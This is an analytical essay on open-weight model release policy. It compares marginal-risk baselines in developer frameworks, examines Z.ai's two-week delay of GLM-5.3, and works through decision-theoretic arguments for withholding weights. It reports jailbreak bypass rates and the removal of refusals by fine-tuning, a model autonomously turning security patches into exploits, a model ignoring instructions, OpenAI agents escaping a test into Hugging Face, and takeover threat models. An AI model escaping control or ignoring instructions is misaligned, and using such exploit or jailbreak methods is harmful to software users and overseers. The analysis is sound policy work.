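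| Test (scores in per cent) | Inkling | Inkling-Small | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only (expert questions) | 29.7 | 31.6 | 40.1 | 35.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 77.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 63.8 | 64.7 | 82.7 | 64.0 |
| FORTRESS, adversarial (resisting harmful requests) | 78.0 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 36.0 |

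Inkling scored 19 points below GLM-5.2 on command-line work, which hacking requires, so it is unlikely to be better at hacking. The scores are much weaker evidence about biology, where specific knowledge matters more.

Inkling-Small did slightly better than Inkling on both software tests with less than a third of the parameters. A compressed copy runs on one Nvidia B300 processor, while Inkling needs four. If no other model of that size had been as capable, publishing Inkling-Small would have given more people access to the same abilities. But DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model of almost the same size, scored the same on a general index of capability. A comparison with public models should therefore consider running costs as well as the highest score.

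The comparison is weakest for audio. Inkling's card has no audio scores for other open-weight models, and Inkling-Small's card has them for only one model from another developer, MiMo V2.5. On the Audio MC test, MiMo V2.5 scored 30.4% and Inkling-Small scored 54.9%. The two were within four points of each other on the other two audio tests. Better audio performance is not an obvious danger, but "existing open-weight models" differ in capability, and a model can be behind on most tests and ahead on one.

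### Where the test came from

The added risk is usually called marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defined it as the extra risk to society from open models compared with closed models, older technology such as web search, or another reference point. Kapoor and colleagues thought people were talking past one another because they assumed different baselines. For example, an open model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but this is less alarming given that the same information is on the internet.

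They proposed six steps for analysing any kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

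When they applied these steps to seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse, they found six of the analyses incomplete. In two analyses of their own, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, much more easily than with older software, and the harm was already happening.

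The cybersecurity judgement rested on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved, which now looks doubtful. Thinking Machines itself cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws and written working exploits without human guidance. As Kapoor and colleagues expected, marginal risk has to be reassessed when capabilities change.

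The American government took up the idea within months. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) used it to consider whether to restrict open weights. In the report's *Background* chapter, a risk is marginal only if it is greater with public weights than with private ones, greater than the risk from other technology or from less capable AI, and greater than the risk from weights that are already public. Thinking Machines' main question closely matches the last of these conditions.

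Most commenters on NTIA's plans favoured the approach. They included Meta, Microsoft and Databricks, which had a commercial interest in open models, but also civil society groups and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to impose restrictions "at this time", but to monitor the evidence and keep the option of restricting some weights later.

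Neither work supports using the comparison alone to approve a release. Kapoor and colleagues write that their framework is incomplete for that purpose because it provides no way to weigh added risk against added benefit and does not cover unforeseen dangers. NTIA warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

### Comparisons written into frameworks

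Thinking Machines made its comparison in an assessment of particular models, but some companies have written comparisons into their rules, where they can affect every later decision.

Meta's 2025 framework made this comparison twice. It covered only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that nobody could yet bring about at the same scale or cost with existing tools and resources. It also used a "uniquely enable" test for the critical level.

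Both tests become easier to pass as other companies release dangerous models. Suppose two companies each publish a model that lets a small group carry out the same attack. Neither model uniquely enables the attack, because the group could use the other one. The outcome is also no longer net new, because existing tools now include the rival's model. Meta had said it might remove outcomes that stopped meeting its criteria, so the framework could have dropped a danger just as public models made it possible.

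Version 2 largely corrects this. Meta now asks whether people could bring about the outcome with existing tools but without general-purpose AI, and its cyber scenarios compare an attack's cost and speed with what would be feasible without frontier AI. A rival's release therefore no longer makes an outcome count as less new. The new main test, whether a model would "substantially contribute" to an attack, avoids the other problem too, because two models can both contribute substantially to the same attack.

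In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with the new model while a control group works without it. Meta's definition still lets the control group use textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". If those include a model as good as the new one, the study will find almost no uplift, even if both models would greatly help someone with only a textbook. Meta could resolve this by adding a group that has no access to AI.

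In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to this provision. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described the same framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

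Those conditions give OpenAI some room to relax its safeguards on a hosted model. If a rival dropped its account checks, OpenAI could loosen its own and still be stricter. The conditions give it much less room to publish weights, because a safeguard that anyone can remove is hardly more protective than none.

Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to following the industry recommendations only where it is confident that other relevant developers are following them too. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's precautions therefore depend partly on those of other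 companies, though OpenAI may do less if a rival does less, while Anthropic will do more if its rivals do more.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, however, it concludes that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company would not keep.

| Comparison | Baseline | Where it appears |
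|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025: "net new" | Existing tools and resources | Framework |
| Meta, 2026: "net new" | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | Framework |
| OpenAI, 2025: adjusting safeguards | A rival's high-risk system | Framework |
| Anthropic, 2026: help with novel weapons | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Framework |
| OpenAI, 2025: gpt-oss | Three open models and the closed model o3 | Release assessment |
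| Thinking Machines, 2026: Inkling | Existing open-weight models | Release assessment |
| Moonshot, 2026: Kimi K3.1 Pro | An open model from DeepSeek, and closed models | Release announcement |

A comparison made for only one release doesn't bind anyone in later releases. The company can also choose its rivals after seeing the scores, and drop the comparison when it becomes inconvenient. But the comparison does no harm if it only informs the reader. Meta compares Muse Spark with both Meta's own thresholds and similar model families, so the rivals' scores add context without replacing the thresholds.

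### Why the baseline decides the answer

Suppose a company fine-tunes its model as an attacker might and gives it to volunteers, who then complete 58% of the steps in a hazardous task. The company's safety framework forbids publishing the model if it adds more than ten percentage points to the share of steps people could complete before. These figures are invented.

| What people have without the new model | Steps completed | Added by the new model | Decision |
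|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and web search | 20% | 38 points | Withhold |
| The best AI models of 2023 | 30% | 28 points | Withhold |
| The best hosted model, with its safeguards working | 35% | 23 points | Withhold |
| The best open-weight model | 54% | 4 points | Publish |
| The best hosted model, with its safeguards bypassed | 70% | −12 points | Publish |

The model is the same in every row. A framework that forbids "significant uplift" without naming a baseline would let the company decide whether the model passes by choosing the baseline.

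The two rows for the hosted model show how much depends on its safeguards. The new weights add nothing in a comparison of raw ability, but that comparison leaves out the filters and account checks that attackers face when using the hosted model, which the developer can improve. Kapoor and colleagues make the related point that nobody should assume a hosted release is safer without examining how well its defences work. The fair baseline is what a determined attacker can get from the hosted model in practice, which probably falls between 35% and 70%.

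The baselines also change differently over time. If a rival publishes weights next month that score 75%, the open-weight baseline rises by 21 points, while the top two rows stay the same. Something similar happened while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss, when two new open models caught up. A company whose model fails the comparison now may therefore pass it later just by waiting for someone else to publish first.

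A fixed date avoids this, but it makes testing harder each year because researchers have to find volunteers who will work without newer AI and keep the old models running for them. Developers may retire hosted models, but open weights from the chosen year would still be available, which makes them the more practical baseline.

A comparison with open models also has to treat all the models alike. If a company removes refusals from its own model but not from its rivals', it will overstate what its release adds, as OpenAI probably did for gpt-oss. Thinking Machines doesn't specify whether it also removed refusals from the comparison models.

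### Ten releases that each add 5%

Suppose every developer compares its model with the best one already public, and publishes if the new model adds less than 10% to the risk. If ten successive releases each raise the risk 5% above the previous one, all ten pass, but together they raise it by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

| Release | Added to the previous release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
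| 2 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 5% | 63% |
| 15 | 5% | 108% |

If the developers had measured risk against the original baseline, the second release would have failed, since 1.05² is 1.1025. With a moving baseline, any number of releases can pass. By the fifteenth, the risk has doubled, though no company has broken its rule or taken what it would call a large step.

The releases may come from ten different companies, and each can truthfully say that it added very little. OpenAI's researchers gave the same warning about gpt-oss.

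Errors in testing make the problem worse. If a test is accurate to within three points, a developer whose model scores two points above the best public model will reasonably call the two comparable. Ten such releases would raise the best public score by 20 points, although no single comparison showed a difference.

The sum depends on each model being somewhat more dangerous than the last. If Thinking Machines is right about Inkling, that release added nothing to the total, because stronger weights were already public. The total grows when a new model is more dangerous than those already public. Moonshot seems to have recognised this when it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability below that of DeepSeek's open model, as measured by Moonshot's own test. A rule that a new model must be no better than the best public one would stop the growth, at least in the skills it covers. Thinking Machines'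 rule is looser, because it allows any increase that is not "material" and doesn't define the word.

Risk may not grow in such regular steps, either. One small improvement could let novices finish an attack they previously had to abandon, and better defences could reduce the risk from every model at once. The arithmetic shows only that limiting each step does not limit the total.

### What withholding would achieve

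The best argument for comparing a model with those already public is that withholding it may prevent no harm. Suppose 100 criminal groups can use an existing open model to break into company networks, and a new model is just as good at this, as cheap and as easy to modify. If the developer withholds the new model's weights, the same 100 groups can keep using the old model, while researchers and businesses lose whatever the new one does better.

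NTIA wanted to avoid treating open models more strictly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. A new release can improve safety if it replaces a less safe model. Inkling resisted 78% of the adversarial requests in FORTRESS, while DeepSeek V4 Pro resisted 36%. If businesses switched from DeepSeek V4 Pro to Inkling, their customers would probably find casual misuse harder. The switch would not affect determined attackers, who could remove the refusals from either model.

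The argument is strongest for a model like Inkling that is behind the leaders. It weakens as a model approaches them, because small advantages may then matter to attackers and there are fewer alternatives. It also requires the alternative to be available now. If a developer publishes today because somebody else will publish an equally dangerous model in four months, attackers still get four extra months.

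The test also gives a lot of influence to the least careful developer. If a company that does little testing publishes a dangerous model without noticing the danger, the test would allow every company that uses it to publish an equally dangerous one. The weakest protections would then set the pace, as Anthropic fears.

Such a mistake also permanently raises the baseline for open models, because nobody can withdraw public weights. The baseline for hosted models can fall again when a developer fixes or shuts down its model.

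### Adding an absolute limit

A developer can prevent this drift by also setting a limit that does not depend on other companies' releases. OpenAI had one for gpt-oss, which it compared both with other models and with its own High threshold. Anthropic also recommends an absolute standard for the industry, under which developers should make a strong argument that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using a model or stealing its weights. Özcan and colleagues also base their access tiers on a model's own safety, and the periodic reviews that Tse and colleagues propose could catch gradual drift.

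An absolute limit is easy to apply when both tests agree. The developer can release a model that is below the limit and adds little, but should keep a model on its own servers if it is above the limit and adds a lot. If a model adds a lot but stays below the limit, the developer can publish it and record the increase, so later developers can see how much room is left.

A model above the limit is a difficult case when equally dangerous weights are already public. Enforcing the limit may then achieve little, but ignoring it would bring back the moving baseline. OpenAI's conditions for adjusting its safeguards suggest a compromise in which the developer withholds the model unless it can justify a public exception. For open weights, the developer should have to name the public models it is using for comparison, fine-tune them the same way as its own, and have an outside evaluator confirm the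 results before release. The new model should be no better than the public ones on any dangerous task and no cheaper to run, so that the exception doesn't raise the baseline for the next developer.

Such an exception still allows more dangerous models to be released, and ten equally dangerous models are harder to guard against than one, because people will adapt them to different tools and languages, and hosting companies will have more altered copies to look for. A developer that uses the exception should at least publish the absolute result beside the marginal one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says Anthropic intends its new risk reports to be candid in this way, even about a model that is dangerous but adds little to what other companies offer.

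The limit must also be based on tests run before release. NTIA noted that most research on what open models can do uses models already released, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model might come only after its release. Worst-case fine-tuning can provide some of that evidence beforehand, but only if the framework already sets a score that would stop publication.

Thinking Machines has not yet published such a score. It calls its post a high-level framework, "not a complete release standard", and leaves open what evidence should justify wider access, how to treat uncertainty, and how to measure whether society's defences are ready. It plans a more detailed framework that will include conditions for stopping. The gap probably mattered little for Inkling, because stronger models were already public. A successor stronger than every other open model would have no stronger open model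 to compare it with.

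## Delaying release: Z.ai and GLM-5.3

In August 2026, Z.ai could not argue that releasing GLM-5.3 would add little to what public weights already offered. In its own tests, the model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2. Z.ai announced the model, kept the weights back for about two weeks while selected partners examined it, and then published them. A delay like this helps if the developer might learn something that changes its decision, or if defenders repair their software in the meantime, but Z.ai's schedule left little room for either.

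### Two weeks in August

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws, but that the model's cyber capability grew faster than Z.ai expected, especially in turning flaws into attacks. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a WIRED article republished by ChinaTechNews, quotes Z.ai's statement that such capabilities "create clear dual-use risks" and that selected security partners would evaluate the model first. Z.ai also conceded that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

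Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (eWeek, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, 2026). The delay applied mainly to the weights. *GLM-5.3*, an 18 August article by the Italian technology company noze, reports that Z.ai reserved the most sensitive exploitation features for vetted partners, but that other customers could already use the model through an API.

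On launch day Z.ai also opened a public ledger of security flaws. Four days later it listed 2,436 findings, 1,097 of them critical or high in severity, in 269 open-source projects. One security company, Clouditera, had submitted 56% of the findings, and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities another 22%. The ledger therefore records the work of a large group of people using Z.ai's models, rather than what GLM-5.3 found alone. The delay did not produce the findings, since they were there on the first day.

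Z.ai published the weights in late August, though accounts differ on the exact day. A later noze article, also titled *GLM-5.3*, gives 25 August, three days before the company's deadline. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article from late August, still lists the weights as due, but reports that Z.ai had already released those of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash. A smaller model from the same family may have some of the same skills, so a developer that delays one variant for safety reasons should test the others before publishing any of them.

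The licence for GLM-5.3 closely follows the permissive MIT licence and allows people to fine-tune the model and share the result. Z.ai added a condition that businesses selling access to the model must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use if they belong to a group with revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. This condition might persuade a large cloud company to monitor its customers, but it does not affect smaller hosts or private copies. Flash, which has 321 billion parameters, comes under the plain MIT licence. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times.

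### What Z.ai tested and repaired

Z.ai said it would spend the two weeks evaluating the model's safety and strengthening its controls, including safeguards that reject malicious requests. It has published little about the results. The model card that accompanies the weights, *GLM-5.3*, gives the same main cyber scores Z.ai announced on 14 August. It doesn't include the partners' findings or describe any change to the safeguards.

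Neither the card nor the press accounts of the announcement name a result that would have stopped publication. Instead, Z.ai committed to a date on the first day: "We will release the weights in two weeks after launch." It might still have postponed the release if a partner had found something alarming, but only by breaking a public promise, as Meta would have with Muse Spark 1.2. The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI followed in November.

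Little of the repair work was visible outside the company. On 18 August, 53 of the 2,436 findings were public and the other 98% were under embargo, meaning the finders keep the details secret while maintainers work on a fix. Some of the embargoed flaws may already have been fixed. But security researchers commonly allow maintainers about 90 days, so two weeks would have been little time to fix even flaws reported on the day of the launch.

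Checking reports takes time as well. noze cites the paper that introduced CyberGym, in which an automated search produced 759 crashes. People examined them by hand and found nine distinct, previously unknown flaws. GLM-5.3 is more capable than the models in that study and may raise fewer false alarms, but somebody still has to read its reports.

OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their most capable cyber models, and have set no date on which the requirement ends. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with near-leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but he gave the warning while Z.ai could still have changed its plan.

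### After publication

Government bodies and private testers soon confirmed that GLM-5.3 was unusually capable. On 17 September CAISI rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model, and that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

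Anthropic published the sharpest criticism on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful safeguards. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors can do, but accepted that defenders could benefit too.

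The comparison with Claude has little bearing on whether Z.ai should have published the weights, because fine-tuning could soon have removed even refusals that resisted every jailbreak. The bypass rates are more useful for judging the delay. Z.ai had said it was adding safeguards against malicious requests. If it did, they were too weak to stop even unskilled attackers, against whom refusals matter most.

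Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial reason to warn against open ones. Some of its opponents have commercial interests too. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an October article in MIT Technology Review, describes a public dispute between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models. Nvidia sells the processors that people use to run open models. CAISI and the Japanese institute have no competing product, but they reported on the model's capability, not on whether Z.ai should have released it.

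Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, offered the most testable reply. He argued in an article that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold people feared and that, more than a month after its release, there was little public evidence that much had changed. People were still challenging him over the article a few weeks after Anthropic's report. He thought that even releasing open weights for Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had restricted in April, would have sped up existing trends without causing a sudden jump in risk.

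In late October, a run of critical flaws in widely used software became known as "Black October", and the Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to cyber incidents were under strain. These events unsettled Lambert (2026), who largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but wrote that he was nervous about it and that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for what was coming.

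None of these reports describes anyone using GLM-5.3 in a real attack. The October disclosures are weak evidence either way, because defenders who scan their own code also produce disclosures. An absence of known attacks is also weak evidence, because private copies send no logs, attackers rarely name their tools, and only two months had passed.

The evidence of defensive use is better. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web-hosting company Vercel, said its engineers had tried using GLM-5.3 to scan websites for bugs, and that he expected the model's low price to help defenders. Z.ai offers a scanning service built on the model.

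### When waiting pays

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed choices of this kind in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government that leaves wild land alone can still build on it later, but if it builds now, it cannot restore the land. If the government expects to learn more about the land's value, it has an extra reason to wait, because building now gives up the chance to act on what it learns. Arrow and Fisher showed that this reason applies even to a decision-maker who is not averse to risk.

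A developer with finished weights faces a similar choice. In this invented example, publishing a safe model brings benefits worth 100, publishing a dangerous one does net harm of 1,000, and never publishing is worth zero. The developer estimates a 5% chance that its model is dangerous. Waiting subtracts 4 for delayed benefits and staff time, but it lets the developer run a test that catches a dangerous model 60% of the time and wrongly fails a safe one 10% of the time.

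| Plan | Benefit − expected harm − cost of waiting | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 95 − 50 | 45 |
| Wait, and publish only if the model passes | 85.5 − 20 − 4 | 61.5 |
| Wait, and publish whatever the result | 95 − 50 − 4 | 41 |
| Wait and publish whatever the result, while defenders cut the harm by a fifth | 95 − 40 − 4 | 51 |
| Wait, publish only if the model passes, and defenders cut the harm by a fifth | 85.5 − 16 − 4 | 65.5 |

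The test is worth waiting for only because the company would act on a bad result. If the company is going to publish anyway, the delay makes things worse unless defenders use it to reduce the harm by more than 8%.

More generally, waiting for a test is better than publishing at once if

*p* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* + *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *d* the chance that the test catches a dangerous model, and *f* the chance that it fails a safe one. *H* is the harm from a dangerous model, *B* the benefit from a safe one, and *c* the loss from waiting. The left side is the expected harm the test prevents, 30 in the example. The right side is the expected benefit lost to false alarms plus the loss from waiting, 13.5 in the example.

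A fairly accurate test can still be useless for the decision. If the company had started with a 0.1% chance of danger, a failed test would have raised it only to about 0.6%. Publishing is worthwhile if the chance is below about 9%, so the company would have published anyway and wasted the wait. If it had started at 30%, a passed test would have lowered the chance only to 16%, and the company should have withheld the model either way. With these figures, the test is worth the wait only if the initial chance is between about 2.3% and 17.6%.

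Waiting loses most of its value if the company can withdraw the model. Suppose it hosts the model, launches at once, runs the same test during the first two weeks, and switches the model off if it fails. If a dangerous model would do its harm evenly over two years, very little of that harm would happen in the first two weeks. This plan is worth about 65, more than the 61.5 from waiting. A company can therefore reasonably release a hosted model before running the last tests, but not an open one.

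Real models are not simply safe or dangerous, and no company knows these probabilities to within a few points. But the calculation does show that unless Z.ai was prepared to break its promise to publish in two weeks, the partners' evaluation could not affect the decision, and the delay could help only through what defenders did with the time.

The same reasoning applies to a second delay. Another two weeks is useful only if it brings a new test, a new fix or some other reason to decide differently. A company that keeps postponing a release without expecting anything new has decided to withhold the model and should say so.

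### How much time defenders need

Defenders have to find a flaw, confirm it, write a fix and get the fix onto users' machines. Attackers can exploit the last step because open-source projects often publish the corrected code before the update reaches users, and anyone who compares the old code with the new can work out what was wrong.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the October experiment, which tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this with Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. The researchers gave the model only public information and simple tools. After an initial instruction, it worked without help and succeeded against every version that was current between 17 September and 26 October, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). Lambert points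 out that a working exploit is only one part of an attack, because the attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

The experiment suggests that a developer should delay a model's release until most users have installed the updates, not just until maintainers have published their fixes, because attackers can read the published fixes while many users are still exposed. It also suggests that software projects should shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it, which would help whether or not anyone delays a model.

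Suppose users get working fixes for half of the remaining reported flaws every 60 days. They would have fixes for 15% of the flaws after two weeks and 65% after 90 days. The harm would fall by less, since attackers with the model can also look for flaws that nobody has reported. Even so, a three-month delay would probably help defenders much more than a two-week delay.

Who has access during the delay matters as much as how long it lasts. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names two Chinese universities and six Chinese security companies and laboratories that worked with Z.ai on the testing. Much of the software in the ledger, such as the Linux kernel, is used worldwide. Defenders elsewhere could use the API during the delay, but apparently without the features Z.ai kept for its partners.

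Anthropic had already given some defenders a longer head start. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, more than four months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, and gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability. Z.ai's extra two weeks therefore matter less for organisations that already had access to such models, but not for everyone else.

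### Withholding without an end date

Some models may stay dangerous for longer than any reasonable delay. The downsides of withholding such a model depend on what it can do. The most explicit attempt to weigh them is Greenblatt (2025), *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, which considers models that can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. Greenblatt expects that publishing the weights of such models would lead to about 100,000 more deaths a year than offering the models only behind good safeguards.

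Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which Greenblatt says killed around 30 million people. An extra 0.1% chance of such a pandemic each year would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. He puts the increase somewhat higher than 0.1% and stresses that the worst outcomes could be far worse than the typical one, which would help account for the remaining deaths. He calls the estimate quite uncertain. If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large.

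Greenblatt nevertheless thinks publishing models at this level probably does more good than harm. He worries most about much more powerful AI systems escaping human control, and gives AI takeover a probability of roughly 30%. Open weights let researchers outside the AI companies study and retrain capable models, and help the public understand what AI can do. He believes both reduce the danger of losing control of later systems.

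The conclusion depends on a very small effect. Greenblatt puts the expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. Reducing that figure by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives, enough to offset one year of the deaths he attributes to open release. Nobody can measure an effect that small. If open weights speed up the development of dangerous AI slightly more than they speed up safety research, publication increases deaths from these later risks as well as from open release itself. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could increase the later risks, but judges that their net effect is favourable.

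For more capable models, however, he thinks open release will probably be harmful once a model can speed up progress in AI algorithms by a factor of about 1.5, or can copy itself and survive without human help. He also expects harm, though less confidently, once models can significantly speed up research into new biological weapons. Even below those levels, he would not campaign for release, and he considers it aggressive for a company to publish such a model on its own authority.

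*The Open-Weight Paradox* raises a more direct objection, that restricting weights can itself reduce safety. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading American models, but their guardrails blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. If every developer had withheld models of that strength, safeguards meant to stop attackers would mainly have obstructed Hugging Face's investigation.

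People disagree about how far to generalise from this incident. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Another interviewee, Papadatos, calls this overstated. The problem could also be remedied without open weights, because a company that hosts a model can verify defenders in advance and relax its filters for them. But defenders would then depend on that company to approve them in time, possibly during an attack, and it may be the company whose model caused the breach.

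Hosted models may also be less safe than Greenblatt assumes. He got his figure of 100,000 deaths by comparing open release with closed models that have high-quality safeguards. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any harmful request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If hosted safeguards stopped only half of the misuse, open release would still add about 50,000 deaths a year. A developer can also patch a hosted model after discovering a jailbreak.

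These arguments weaken the case for withholding a model from everyone much more than the case for withholding its weights from the public. Greenblatt himself says the benefits of publication would be substantially lower if AI companies gave safety researchers better access. A developer could let vetted researchers fine-tune a withheld model and examine its internals on the developer's own machines, and could offer defenders a version with fewer filters. But such contracts cannot prevent the concentration of power as open weights can, because the developer still chooses who gets access. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing that concentration the clearest argument for open models.

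For a model like GLM-5.3, this points to a longer delay with wider access, at least until users had fixes for more of the embargoed flaws. It doesn't show that Z.ai should have withheld the weights permanently, because other open models were improving so quickly that the benefit would have shrunk within months, and the public evidence of harm so far is thin. Defences against a model that could help an amateur cause a pandemic take years rather than weeks to build, so waiting for them could easily mean withholding the weights for as long as the model is useful.

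### Rules that allow a refusal

A framework makes withholding a real option only if the company can refuse to release a model without breaking a promise, so the company should announce a release date only after it has decided to release. Z.ai could have promised a decision in two weeks instead of a release. Thinking Machines also wants access to widen in stages, but a stage adds little protection if the model moves to the next one just because a set time has passed.

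Someone must also have the authority to refuse a release. This should be a named person or committee whose pay and targets don't depend on the launch, and their silence should count as a refusal. Financial pressure makes refusing harder for some companies than for others. Z.ai's shares fell nearly 4% on the day it announced GLM-5.3, and an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence called its commercial position "completely unsustainable". But Z.ai was already selling the model through subscriptions and its API, so withholding the weights would not have ended that income and might have protected it.

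The framework has to specify which tests count, how they are run, and which results stop publication. In the CyberGym paper, the same model with the same tools succeeded 3% of the time when it received the least information about a flaw and 17% when it received the most. CyberGym also tests whether a model can trigger a known flaw, which is a different skill from finding a new one. On ExploitGym, Z.ai adjusted the time limits for each model's speed, so the limits it reports are not clock hours. A company that can choose such settings after seeing the scores can move a model to either side of a threshold.

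Evidence from outside the company should also count. Partners who examine a model before release should report to whoever can refuse to release it, and the company should publish at least a summary of their findings before it publishes the weights. If the delay is meant to help defenders, the framework needs a measure of whether it has helped, such as the share of serious reported flaws for which most users have installed a fix. With a target of 80% and the invented repair rate above, the wait would last about 140 days.

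Finally, the company has to decide in advance what would make it reconsider a decision not to release the weights. Reasons could include new defences, a cheaper and more lasting safeguard, another developer's release of weights that are at least as dangerous, or a finding that the original test overstated the danger. A fixed review, perhaps every six months, would keep a refusal from becoming permanent just because nobody revisited it. The person asking for release should have to show what has changed since the last decision. Commercial pressure will have grown by then, but it should not count as a relevant change because it is not evidence about the model.

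## A framework written for open weights: Concordia AI and Z.ai, November 2026

When Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it had not named any test result that would stop the release. In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, produced a framework for release decisions. Five of the contributors work for Concordia and three for Z.ai. Tse and colleagues go further than Meta or OpenAI in working out what a developer can no longer do once its weights are public, but they leave each developer to decide how much stricter its limits should be as a result.

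### What the framework adapts

Tse and colleagues started from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, a general document that Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2026. It has six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the results, mitigating the risks, and governance, which covers who is responsible for the other five. At each stage, Tse and colleagues looked for steps that work only if the developer can restrict access, monitor use or withdraw the model, and proposed substitutes that do not need that control.

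At the analysis stage, for example, the developer has to test altered versions of the model as well as the one it releases, and outside auditors need the weights to do the same. At the governance stage, a company's risk committee has no authority over people who modify or host the model after release, so those people need their own procedures. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies a released model for a harmful purpose.

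The thresholds come from Framework 2.0, which uses red and yellow lines. A red line is an unacceptable outcome. A yellow line is an early warning that a model is nearing one, and crossing it obliges the developer to take stronger precautions. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had proposed yellow lines as a complement to company policies such as Anthropic's, with basic testing for models below the line and more rigorous checks above it. Framework 2.0 has red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control.

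The Shanghai laboratory had already applied an earlier version of these lines to models. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), no model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or for uncontrolled AI research. Because a red line is an outcome, a test before release cannot show directly that a model has crossed it. Evaluators have to judge from the test results whether the model could cause that outcome.

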